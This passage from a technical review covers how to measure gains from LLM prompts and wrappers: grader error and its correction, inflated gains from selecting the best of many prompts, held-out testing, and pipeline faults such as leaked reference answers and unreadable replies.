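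The grader's mistakes can also cluster on a few questions. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) describes a check of 100 randomly chosen answers from a test of long-term memory in chatbots. A human and the automated grader both reached a definite verdict on 98 of them and agreed on 91. The human was stricter in six of the seven disagreements, and five of the seven came from a single question. Two human graders agreed about as often, on 89 of 96 answers, so some of the disagreement probably comes from unclear cases rather than grader errors.

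### Grading open-ended answers

Graders are much less reliable when they assess the quality of a text. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models grade the same texts three times with identical prompts and settings. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, with 0.8 conventionally considered good. The correction for chance matters because two graders who each accept 95% of answers at random would agree about 90% of the time.

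| Grader | Is the summary consistent with the article? | Which of two chatbot conversations is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3-32B, the most consistent grader, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Moon's main grader reached 0.95 on a similar chance-corrected scale for short answers. That score measured agreement with independent labels, which should be harder to achieve than agreement between repeated runs of the same grader.

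In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini choose the better of two answers for 29 tasks in ten categories, and repeated each judgment 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a grader's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict. The rate was below 5% on knowledge tasks, but there were only three of those. It reached 56% on one reasoning task, and could exceed 50% because the graders could also declare a tie. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality to make the test demanding, so the average overstates the inconsistency for pairs where one answer is clearly better.

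Repeating the grading helps with this kind of error. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases, and a majority of 11 matched it in 95%. Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared verdicts with human labels. On the summaries, taking the majority of three runs raised average accuracy across the two kinds of label by one to three points. Turning off random sampling made the graders consistent but slightly lowered that average.

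Taking the majority verdict over repeated gradings does not remove a grader's consistent preference. The two graders' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 tasks, even after 50 repetitions each. On a subset of ten tasks, rewording the grading prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases. GPT-4o mini also favored the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan attributes this to a preference for whichever answer comes first, but GPT-4o mini had written all the A answers, so it may have preferred its own style.

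To grade a short factual answer, a grader compares a name or date with a reference, so it doesn't need to know the fact. SimpleQA keeps this comparison simple by asking questions with only one right answer. It would ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, rather than where they met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both places they met. But to choose between two summaries or project plans, a grader has to weigh accuracy against clarity and completeness, often without a reference. If the two are about equally good, small random differences can decide which one it picks.

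A developer who measures a wrapper's effect on short factual answers can therefore expect grading errors of one to three percent. With errors that small, the developer can detect the seven-point gain from thinking, but not a one-point gain from an expert role unless the errors are the same in both conditions.

### Correcting scores with human labels

If people grade a sample of the answers, a developer can estimate *s* and *r* and solve the formula for the measured score to find the true accuracy:

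corrected score = (measured score + *r* − 1) / (*s* + *r* − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the false-gain example, it gives (0.52 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.50 for the wrapper, so the gain disappears. Estimating the error rates from the baseline's answers alone and applying them to both conditions would instead raise the false gain from 2.0 to 2.1 points.

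The correction adds uncertainty because the labelled sample is small. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that takes both samples into account. Apart from small adjustments, the standard error is

SE = √(*M*(1 − *M*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₀ + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁) / (*s* + *r* − 1),

where *M* is the measured score on *n* questions, *p* is the corrected score, and the labelled sample contains *n*₀ wrong answers and *n*₁ correct ones. In simulations with 1,000 questions and 200 labels, these intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few values where the two kinds of error happened to cancel.

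Correcting a small gain for grader error takes many human labels. Suppose people grade 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in each condition of the false-gain example. Even with unlimited questions, uncertainty in the grader's error rates would give the corrected gain a standard error of about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the false gain. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take more than 5,000 labels.

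In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend a different correction, prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it measures how much higher the grader scores the labelled sample than people do, then subtracts that difference from the score on the full set. They prove that it has lower variance in large samples than dividing by *s* + *r* − 1. With the same 400 labels, the standard error in the example would be about 1.7 points, so the improvement is slight when the grader is already good.

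For a paired comparison, having people check the discordant questions is more efficient, since the measured gain comes entirely from them. With 1,000 questions and 10% discordant, that means reading 200 answers, two per question. The checkers also need a random sample of the other questions, because a loss can go undetected if a lenient grader accepts the wrapper's wrong answer to a question the baseline got right.

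The correction divides by *s* + *r* − 1, so when that value is close to zero, it magnifies any error in the estimates and becomes unstable. At zero, the grader accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, so its verdicts carry no information. Lee and colleagues also worked out when correction is better than averaging the human labels. If the true accuracy is about 50% and the grader is equally good on correct and wrong answers, it must be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, was accurate enough, though graders of short factual answers easily are.

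*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a correction can fail. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
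| Same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate error rates for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the uncorrected verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made its apparent lead nearly three times as large. This correction divides the measured gap by *s* + *r* − 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers, so a gap of −12.7 became about −33. For Gemma's answers the value was only 0.09, which means the grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model made the interval too wide to be useful.

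Values this low suggest that the grader had no answer key, since comparing a multiple-choice answer with a key is easy. The test also compared two different models, whose answers probably differ more than one model's answers with and without a wrapper. The mathematics result is more worrying for wrapper tests, because the shared correction gave the wrong model a significant lead even though the grader's *s* + *r* − 1 was moderate for both models and did not differ significantly between them. Fiedler recommends reporting this value for each condition, with a confidence interval for the difference, and making weaker claims when the value is low or differs between conditions.

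### Variation between graders and prompts

A developer usually picks one grader and one grading prompt, and another reasonable choice would give a somewhat different score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats these choices as further sources of random error. Leaving out the interactions between them, the variance of a score is

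*σ*²(questions)/*N* + *σ*²(prompts)/*V* + *σ*²(graders)/*G*

for *N* questions, *V* prompts and *G* graders. Adding questions reduces only the first term. For example, if the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 1.5 points and graders typically differ by 2 points, the total is 2.5 points. With ten times as many questions, it is still about 2.1.

Messing tested the effect on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using three graders and five prompts. The target was the average score over all 15 combinations. Ordinary 95% intervals from a single grader and prompt were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons but contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000. As the sample grew, each interval narrowed around the score for its own grader and prompt instead of the overall average.

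The largest source of variance depends on the task. On a safety test with 141 responses, differences between three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three prompts would halve the standard error but cost nine times as much.

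MMLU needs no grading model, because a program can compare the chosen letter with the answer key. Differences between MMLU questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in results, and prompt wording for 2.7%. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that did not ask for a letter, because many of its replies were cut off before the model answered. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%, so one formatting mistake could matter more than all the ordinary variation in wording.

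These shares apply to the score of a single system, and they overstate the problem for a wrapper test. The same grader normally marks both conditions, so if it is equally strict with both, most of that strictness cancels out of the gain. A grader that is more lenient with the wrapper's answers would inflate the gain. Messing's model does not include that kind of interaction between grader and system, so a developer would have to check for it by grading both conditions with a second model and seeing whether the gain stays the same.

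Messing did measure how a wrapper's effect varies between models, using 17 models and six wrappers on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. After accounting for the average effects of each model and each wrapper, Messing found that combinations still differed with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A wrapper that helps one model by a few points may therefore do nothing for another.

### A case from industry

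*Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods for reducing hallucinations at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment. GPT-5 wrote answers with and without each method, then graded each pair itself on accuracy, clarity and directness. The tasks were a project plan, a report on a software failure and two equipment faults. After 100 runs, the team revised four of the methods and tried the new versions ten times.

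| Method | Better | Same | Worse | Better after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt until two successive answers are similar | 75 | 18 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Extract the facts, then write from them | 34 | 25 | 41 | 8 of 10 |
| Divide the work among four agents | 80 | 19 | 1 | 10 of 10 |
| Add descriptions of the equipment | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 (not revised) |
| Add a glossary of technical terms | 77 | 22 | 1 | 6 of 10 |

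The last two methods supply outside information, so their results say nothing about whether a wrapper can improve recall.

The grader was probably biased when it compared answers from the first method. This method sends the model the same prompt again without including its earlier answers, so the final answer is just another sample from the baseline prompt. The method stops when two successive answers are similar, which might slightly favor typical answers, but an unbiased grader should still prefer the first and last answers about equally often. The grader preferred the last answer in 75 runs and the first in seven. Position is an unlikely cause because the team randomized the order of the two answers. In another comparison, the grader's explanation mentioned "the Method response", which suggests that its input identified which answer came from the method under test.

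The researchers acknowledge that a model may favor its own style and longer answers. One of them read 20 of the results for the equipment descriptions and agreed that the answers were more useful, but noted that the grader penalized wordiness less than an engineer would.

A result of ten wins in ten also proves less than it seems to. If a method's true chance of winning is *q*, it wins ten times in a row with probability *q*¹⁰. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the value at which this probability is 2.5%:

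*q* = 0.025^(1/10) = 0.69.

Ten wins out of ten are therefore compatible with a true rate of 69%, lower than the 75% and 80% that the two original methods achieved. A method still winning 80% of the time would win all ten about 11% of the time. The glossary's fall from 77% to six in ten could also be chance. Only the second method's improvement is too large to attribute to chance, since a method that wins 34% of the time would win eight or more out of ten in about one test in 250. The first version of the second method had dropped some of the original requirements when it extracted the facts, and the revision restored the full prompt.

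These percentages come from repeated runs of one fixed task per method, so even 100 wins out of 100 show only that the grader reliably preferred the method on that task. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests on varied tasks with a different grader.

### Errors in the reference answers

A perfect grader still gives wrong verdicts if the reference answer is wrong. Wei and colleagues found several kinds of problem in the roughly 3% of SimpleQA questions that are faulty. Some questions are ambiguous, such as one that asks for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asks when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and reputable websites disagree on the date. A question about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition has two right answers, 2014 and 2015.

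If 3% of the questions have faulty reference answers, and the wrapper does not change how often the model's answers match them, a three-point gain on the sound questions becomes 2.9 points on the full set. The faulty questions matter more when a model is close to a perfect score. If a model scores 91%, they could account for a third of its apparent errors, and a wrapper could not remove those errors by making the model more accurate.

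A wrapper can also change the answers to faulty questions in a consistent direction. Suppose a reference answer repeats a popular mistake that the model also learned in training. If the model answers directly, it repeats the mistake and is marked correct. If a wrapper makes it check its answer, it may correct the mistake and be marked wrong. A wrapper may also make the model mention both possible years, which the grader marks as wrong. If 3% of the questions are faulty and the wrapper lowers the rate of matching answers on them from 60% to 40%, the score falls by 0.6 points, which would hide more than half of a one-point gain.

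A cleaned set such as SimpleQA Verified reduces this error. Adding more questions of the same quality would not, and neither would human grading against the same reference answers. Human graders need to look up the facts themselves, at least for the discordant questions.

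## Choosing the best of many prompts

Developers usually try several prompts or wrappers on the same questions and keep the one with the highest score. Even if the grader makes no mistakes, that score probably overstates the winner's accuracy, because it likely won partly by luck.

### The chance baseline

Suppose a developer compares 20 prompts with the baseline, and none is truly better or worse. Each measured gain has a standard error of 1 point, as in a paired comparison on 1,000 questions when a prompt changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of them. Any one prompt's measured gain is zero on average, but the best of the 20 shows an average gain of about 1.9 points (the chance baseline) because picking the highest score discards the unlucky results.

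For *N* prompts with independent errors,

chance baseline = *κ* × SE,

where *κ* is the average of the largest of *N* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives results for a standard error of 1 point when every true gain is zero.

| Prompts tried | Average gain of the best | Gain that the best exceeds 5% of the time | Chance that at least one gain looks significant |
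|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 1.6 points | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 12% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 40% |
| 36 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 60% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 92% |

The chance baseline rises slowly with the number of prompts but in direct proportion to the standard error. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the best of 20 useless prompts appears to gain an average of 5.9 points.

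In practice the errors are not independent. The developer compares every prompt with the same baseline run, so if that run was unlucky, all 20 prompts look better. Prompts with similar wording also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If each pair of measured gains has correlation *ρ*, the chance baseline becomes

*κ* × SE × √(1 − *ρ*).

If the prompts' gains have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 prompts shows an average gain of 1.3 points by chance, instead of 1.9 with no correlation. Large accidental gains are still almost as common, because a baseline that scores low by chance raises all the gains at once. The best prompt has a 5% chance of gaining more than about 2.6 points, down only slightly from 2.8.

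Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how similarly rewrites of the same instruction behave. Their figures imply correlations of about 0.40 to 0.56 between rewrites, which would put the chance baseline for 20 prompts between 1.2 and 1.4 points.

Choosing the top-scoring prompt still makes sense when some prompts are better than others. Suppose the true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of half a point, and the measurement errors are independent with a standard error of 1 point. On average, the top scorer of 20 prompts then has a measured gain of 2.1 points and a true gain of 0.4. It is a better choice than a random prompt, but its measured gain is about five times its true gain.

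### Rewriting a prompt until the score rises

Selection also happens without a formal search. A developer may keep rewriting a prompt and checking the score until it has risen by two points. Even if no rewrite has any effect, the developer has a 37% chance of reaching that target within 20 attempts, assuming independent errors and a standard error of 1 point. Anyone who sees only the final prompt cannot tell how many attempts came before it. Choosing the model, question set or parser after seeing the scores has the same effect as trying more prompts.

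Keeping only the rewrites that score higher can still lower accuracy. Hu and Tang consider a rewrite that lowers true accuracy by one standard error. If the standard error is 1 point, this rewrite scores higher than the old prompt 16% of the time. In those cases, it appears to add half a point on average but actually lowers accuracy by a full point.

Harmful rewrites were common in their experiments, which had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they need (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solving math word problems (GSM8K). The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace, depending on the setting.

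### Testing the best gain against chance

A developer who has kept the results for each question can estimate the chance baseline directly. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, did this for three classification tasks, none of which tests factual recall. In one, CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic. Eight groups of comments each mention a different identity, such as a religion or race, and the score is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

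They compared 36 prompts with a starting prompt. Automatic search programs wrote 25 of them, and the other 11 were one-line edits. The test has five steps:

1. Build a new test set by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, while keeping the same number in each group and class.
2. Calculate every prompt's gain over the starting prompt on the new set.
3. Subtract the gain that the same prompt had on the original set. What remains is noise, as if no prompt were better than the starting one.
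4. Record the largest of the 36 remainders.
5. Repeat this 4,000 times. The average of the recorded values is the chance baseline. The share of them that are at least as large as the best observed gain is the *p*-value.

Each new set contains the same examples for every prompt, so the test automatically accounts for correlation. It also needs no further model calls.

| Task | Prompts | Best gain | Chance baseline | *p*-value |
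|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 0.74 |
| Toxic comments in six languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another?) | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.014 |

On CivilComments, the best prompt's gain was smaller than chance alone would produce. The gain on MultiNLI passed the test. The gain on multilingual comments was almost as large but did not pass.

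The chance baseline also depends on how correlated the prompts' gains are. The confidence intervals on CivilComments were only about a quarter wider than on MultiNLI, but the chance baseline was nearly twice as high. Marchenko and Somov explain that the lowest-scoring group on CivilComments often changed from one resample to the next, which made the prompts' gains less correlated. Scoring prompts by their lowest group also made the chance baseline about three times as large as it would be for accuracy on the whole set. Most factual benchmarks report a plain average, so their chance baselines should be lower for the same number of questions.

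### Whether the gain appears on new questions

A more direct check is to score the chosen prompt on held-out questions. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, did both checks for DeepSeek V4 Flash. They used two search programs. GEPA has a language model read the tested model's failures and rewrite the prompt, and SkillOpt edits a document of advice that goes before the question. The tasks were competition mathematics and HotpotQA, where each question came with paragraphs to read.

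| Search | Candidates | Gain on selection questions | Typical best gain by chance | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | +1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | +0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 20 | +6.0 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, mathematics | 3 | +6.0 | 1.9 | +4.4 |

Gains are in points on the score each program used for selection. Two searches showed the same six-point gain on mathematics, but only the one that tried three candidates produced a lasting improvement. Even a large gain on the selection questions may not carry over to held-out ones. With Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the HotpotQA selection questions but lost 3.2 on the held-out questions.

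The gap can be much larger when the selection set is small. Testing Qwen3.5-4B, Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from the best prompt it had already found and measured the further gain on the selection questions and on 600 held-out ones.

| Task | Selection questions | Gain on them | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 25.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
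| Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 questions, each answer is worth 6.25 points, so a gain of 25 points amounts to four more correct answers.

More selection questions made the reported gain more accurate but did not always lead to a better prompt. In a longer search from a one-sentence prompt, GEPA's held-out gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 selection questions and 19.0 with 256. Because the small set took less compute to run, GEPA could collect 91 candidates instead of nine. A small set can therefore be enough to find a good prompt, as long as the developer measures the gain on other questions.

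Holding even a few questions out of the selection makes the estimated gain more accurate. In loops with 16 selection questions, Hu and Tang scored the first and last prompts on 64 held-out questions. This removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still far too large for judging most wrappers.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) compared selection gains with held-out gains on a wider range of tasks: classifying hearsay evidence, answering MMLU questions, following formatting instructions, solving competition mathematics problems, and removing private details from requests. Across 17 revised prompts, the average gain was 7.9 points on the selection questions and 5.2 on held-out questions. The held-out gain was therefore 66% of the selection gain, though the paper's conclusion gives 61%. The share is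 uncertain because the test sets had only 30 to 66 questions each.

### A selected prompt whose gain held

Selection can find real improvements. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) give a well-tested example in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA to rewrite the prompts of an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. They evaluated the agent with a composite score from 0 to 1 that mainly measured citation quality and fell to zero if the answer was wrong.

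GEPA chose among seven candidate prompts using 24 tasks, on which the winner gained 0.202. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, the same prompt gained 0.079 (confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). Two more searches with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112 on those held-out tasks. The improvement was therefore real, but the first winner's gain was about 2.6 times as large on the tasks used to select it as on the held-out tasks.

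Most of the gain came from better citations. On 200 of the held-out tasks, the score for correct answers rose only from 0.895 to 0.925. The new prompt included instructions to attach one claim to each citation and to check that the cited page supported it. A prompt can convey such rules, which apply to any topic.

Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers that GEPA had copied from the training questions. Even on those questions, the prompt gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics, so the copied answers didn't cause the overstatement. Lumer and colleagues attribute it to selecting the prompt on few tasks with an inconsistent grader.

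### Correcting for selection with SIREN

Setting questions aside leaves fewer for choosing the prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN that uses each question for both purposes, but never at the same time. It starts after the search has produced a fixed shortlist of prompts, and it needs a pool of questions that the search did not use:

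1. Split the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on one half and turn the scores into weights, with higher scores getting more weight.
3. Score the prompts on the other half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in their experiments, and average the results.

SIREN gets a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the questions and recalculating the result. The calculation includes each question's effect on both the weights and the final scores.

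The researchers tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro, using 11 open-weight models and two search methods. Reporting the winner's score on the whole pool overstated the reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

Luck does not explain all of that overstatement. The reference value is the accuracy of the weighted mixture of prompts, and the weights in the experiments were nearly equal. A prompt that scored 40% received only about 11% more weight than one that scored 30%, so the best prompt may truly be more accurate than the mixture.

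A simpler method, also included in the results, picks the best prompt on one half of the pool, scores it on the other half, and averages the scores over ten splits. The winning prompt's score on the whole pool was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average. For a developer who plans to use one prompt, this gap is a better estimate of how much luck adds to the score, and it is about the size of the gains from many step-by-step instructions and expert roles.

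### Using the prompt with another model

A gain that holds on new questions may still depend on the model. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved Gemma 3 12B on the group where it had been weakest, two on MultiNLI and two on toxic comments in Amharic. When they ran the same prompts on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B, none of the gains held on either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. Lucky selection would make a gain shrink towards zero but not become a significant loss, so the prompts had probably adapted to errors particular to Gemma.

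*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results on chess puzzles. The study tested prompts chosen for one model on other models, in 49 combinations. Average accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt that most improved the model it was chosen for, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven other models worse.

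Some prompts tuned on one model also work well on others. *UPA* (2026) reports that prompts tuned with GPT-4o models still beat those from competing methods on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. But *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found no reliable transfer for GEPA prompts on algebra and GPQA. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used to search for the prompts, the GPQA score rose from 88.9% to 94.4%. The paper's published scores are all multiples of 1/36, so this gain may amount to only two questions. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a handwritten step-by-step prompt beat the GEPA prompt on both tasks.

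### Prompt searches on factual questions

Few prompt searches have used closed-book questions about plain facts. The closest evidence comes from exam questions and other knowledge-heavy test sets, where the gains are small or absent.

In tests by Mitra and Mahmud, revised prompts for six MMLU subjects raised scores by 2.9 points on the questions used to select the prompts and by 2.6 points on held-out questions, so the gain shrank only slightly. But the held-out test was too small to establish that the gain was real. For GPT-4o mini, the final prompts corrected 31 of 393 held-out answers and made 23 correct answers wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini, they corrected 17 and made eight wrong. Neither difference is significant under McNemar's test.

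Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, searched for better prompts for Qwen3.8-Flash, a reasoning model, on 190 GPQA Diamond questions. Five conditions scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, all below the 87.3% reported for the plain prompt. GEPA rejected every rewrite it tried in 28 rounds. Its final prompt scored 88.6% when retested, a difference within the variation between runs of the same text. Yang and Li conclude that prompt search cannot supply missing knowledge. The result fits that view but rules out only large gains, because a test with 190 questions would usually miss a true gain of less than about six points. The searches were also very short.

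Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Elicitation*, tested more broadly, on 15 knowledge-heavy question sets. Three prompt-search methods that mainly reworded the instructions raised or lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 only slightly. They then had another model identify the facts behind the wrong answers and write them into the prompt, which raised scores by about 6% on average. Like web search, this method adds outside information.

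Prompt search can produce much larger gains when the starting prompt limits the model. Han and Kim (2026) report in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* that three search programs raised exact match on HotpotQA by 21 to 34 points. The winning prompts made the model reason before giving its answer in the required format. In Giummarra and colleagues' HotpotQA tests, both models already reasoned before answering, and neither search program improved on the one-line prompts. When a search starts from a prompt without reasoning, its gains may therefore come only from adding reasoning, which thinking models already do.

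## Controls that rule out other causes of a higher score

A wrapper can raise a model's score by too much to be luck, and do so again on new questions, without making the model more accurate. Xu and Chen describe such a case, which began with an automatic search for a better wrapper around Qwen3-1.7B-Longevity, a small model tuned by its developers on data about the biology of ageing. In some of the questions, the model had to work out a person's age group from health data.

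The search started from a setup that gave the model 64 tokens for its thinking and answer combined. It found an apparent improvement in which, whenever the first call used nearly all its tokens, the wrapper called the model again and told it not to think. This produced more readable answers, and did so again on a second batch of questions.

Later audits found that the program calling the model had also been sending it the reference answer, formatted as one of the model's own earlier replies. Every past call the researchers could check had this fault, so running a second batch through the same program could not reveal it. They found it by comparing the number of input tokens the server reported with the number in the prompt they had meant to send. The difference matched the length of the reference answer.

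With the fault fixed, the researchers ran another test on 556 new questions. The starting setup gave no readable answers. Every first call used nearly all its tokens, so the rescue meant asking every question again with thinking off. Turning thinking off from the start, which the search had never tried, scored 1.2 points higher than the rescue (confidence interval −2.8 to 5.2) and used 47% as many tokens.

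### A 34-point gain that only matched a constant answer

Xu and Chen followed this up with four preregistered studies, whose hypotheses, analysis and decision rules they wrote down before running the tests. In one, they used the search program GEPA to look for better prompts for Qwen3-14B on the ageing questions. The model scored 20.3% with thinking off and no added prompt. Two prompts found by GEPA raised the score to 54.0% and 54.5%.

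But a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 53.9%. On questions about whether a person would survive ten years, "Yes" was correct 84% of the time. With the searched prompts, the model said "Yes" in 94.6% and 98.2% of its readable answers, compared with 16.2% without them. The prompts also raised the share of readable answers from 56% to over 99%. With them, the model scored higher than the constant answer on questions about which of two people was older, but lower on those about age groups.

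The table compares this result with four other sets of questions. The last four rows are for SmolLM3-3B, and Qwen3-1.7B gave a similar pattern.

| Question set | Task | Thinking off | Two searched prompts | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing questions | predict age or survival from health data | 20.3% | 54.0%, 54.5% | 53.9% |
| Autocast | predict the outcome of an event | 53.2% | 72.1%, 72.4% | 71.6% |
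| Financial PhraseBank | judge the sentiment of a sentence | 61.5% | 75.7%, 73.9% | 58.0% |
| BoolQ | answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 84.1% | 83.8%, 84.1% | 61.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | answer exam questions | 35.3% | 35.3%, 35.3% | 11.4% |

The searched prompts clearly beat both the constant answer and the plain model on Financial PhraseBank, but that task requires the model to interpret a sentence, not recall a fact. MMLU-Pro is the only dataset in the table that mainly tests stored knowledge, though it also tests reasoning. Across the two models, three of the four MMLU-Pro searches ended with the empty prompt they started from. The fourth found a prompt that scored 0.8 points higher, well within the margin of error.

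The fourth study came closer to testing factual recall. It used CREAK, a set of claims about people, places and things that the model must label true or false. With prompts from a search in which 80% of the claims were false, Qwen3-1.7B recognized 57.6% of the true claims in the test. With prompts from a search that used equal numbers of true and false claims, it recognized 74.9%. The prompts from the lopsided search did better on false claims, so a test that was also mostly false claims would have hidden the problem. A short handwritten instruction scored higher than the average prompt from each version of the search, for both models tested.

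### Faults that persist in a replication

Xu and Chen also took six faults from the original project and put them into a test pipeline one at a time. They measured how much each fault shifted the reported result on two samples of questions. In nine of 20 combinations of fault and model, the shift exceeded five points on the first sample and reappeared at about the same size on the second. For example, one fault made the scoring program treat unreadable replies to some questions as the answer "A". It raised SmolLM3-3B's score by 20.8 points on the first sample and 22.3 on the second.

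Seven of those nine results follow almost automatically from how the fault works, so they are weak evidence of how often replication fails in general. In the other 11 combinations, the shift was too small or too uncertain to meet the rule. For example, sending the reference answers raised Intern-S1-mini's score by 14.2 points on one sample and 16.4 on the other, but the samples were too small to show that the two shifts were within five points of each other. In at least three of the 11, a replication-based check flagged the faulty pipeline but not the fault-free one.

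Comparing input token counts revealed the leaked answers for all three models in the first study and did not falsely flag any of the seven pipelines without faults. The check takes almost no extra work because most servers report the number of input tokens with each reply.

### Separating readable answers from better answers

Most scoring programs count an unreadable reply as wrong. A wrapper can therefore raise accuracy by making the model finish within its token limit or put its answer in the expected format. To measure how much of a gain comes from this, a developer can sort the questions by whether the program could read the reply with and without the wrapper.

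The table does this for SmolLM3-3B on 799 MMLU-Pro questions, using counts calculated from Xu and Chen's published figures. One setting allowed 512 tokens for thinking and the answer combined, and the other turned thinking off and allowed 1,500 tokens.

| Readable replies | Questions | Correct with limited thinking | Correct with thinking off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only with thinking off | 529 | 0 | 225 | +225 |
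| In both settings | 81 | 68 | 57 | −11 |
| Only with limited thinking | 13 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| In neither | 176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 799 | 78 | 282 | +204 |

Turning thinking off raised accuracy by 25.5 points, all of it from replies that became readable. On the 81 questions with readable replies in both settings, accuracy fell. In general,

gain = (correct answers among newly readable replies − correct answers lost to unreadable replies + net change where both replies are readable) / number of questions.

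This arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't show that the model had found the 225 correct answers before the token limit cut it off. The model finished thinking about the 81 questions within 512 tokens, so they may be easier than the rest, and a change in accuracy on them may not apply to the others.

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) used the same split on models that revise their own answers. If the first reply is unreadable and the revised one is readable, the model appears to have corrected itself. With the original prompts, revisions often ran out of tokens, and revising seemed to lower accuracy. After the researchers repaired the prompts, most of the remaining unreadable replies were first answers, and revising seemed to help.

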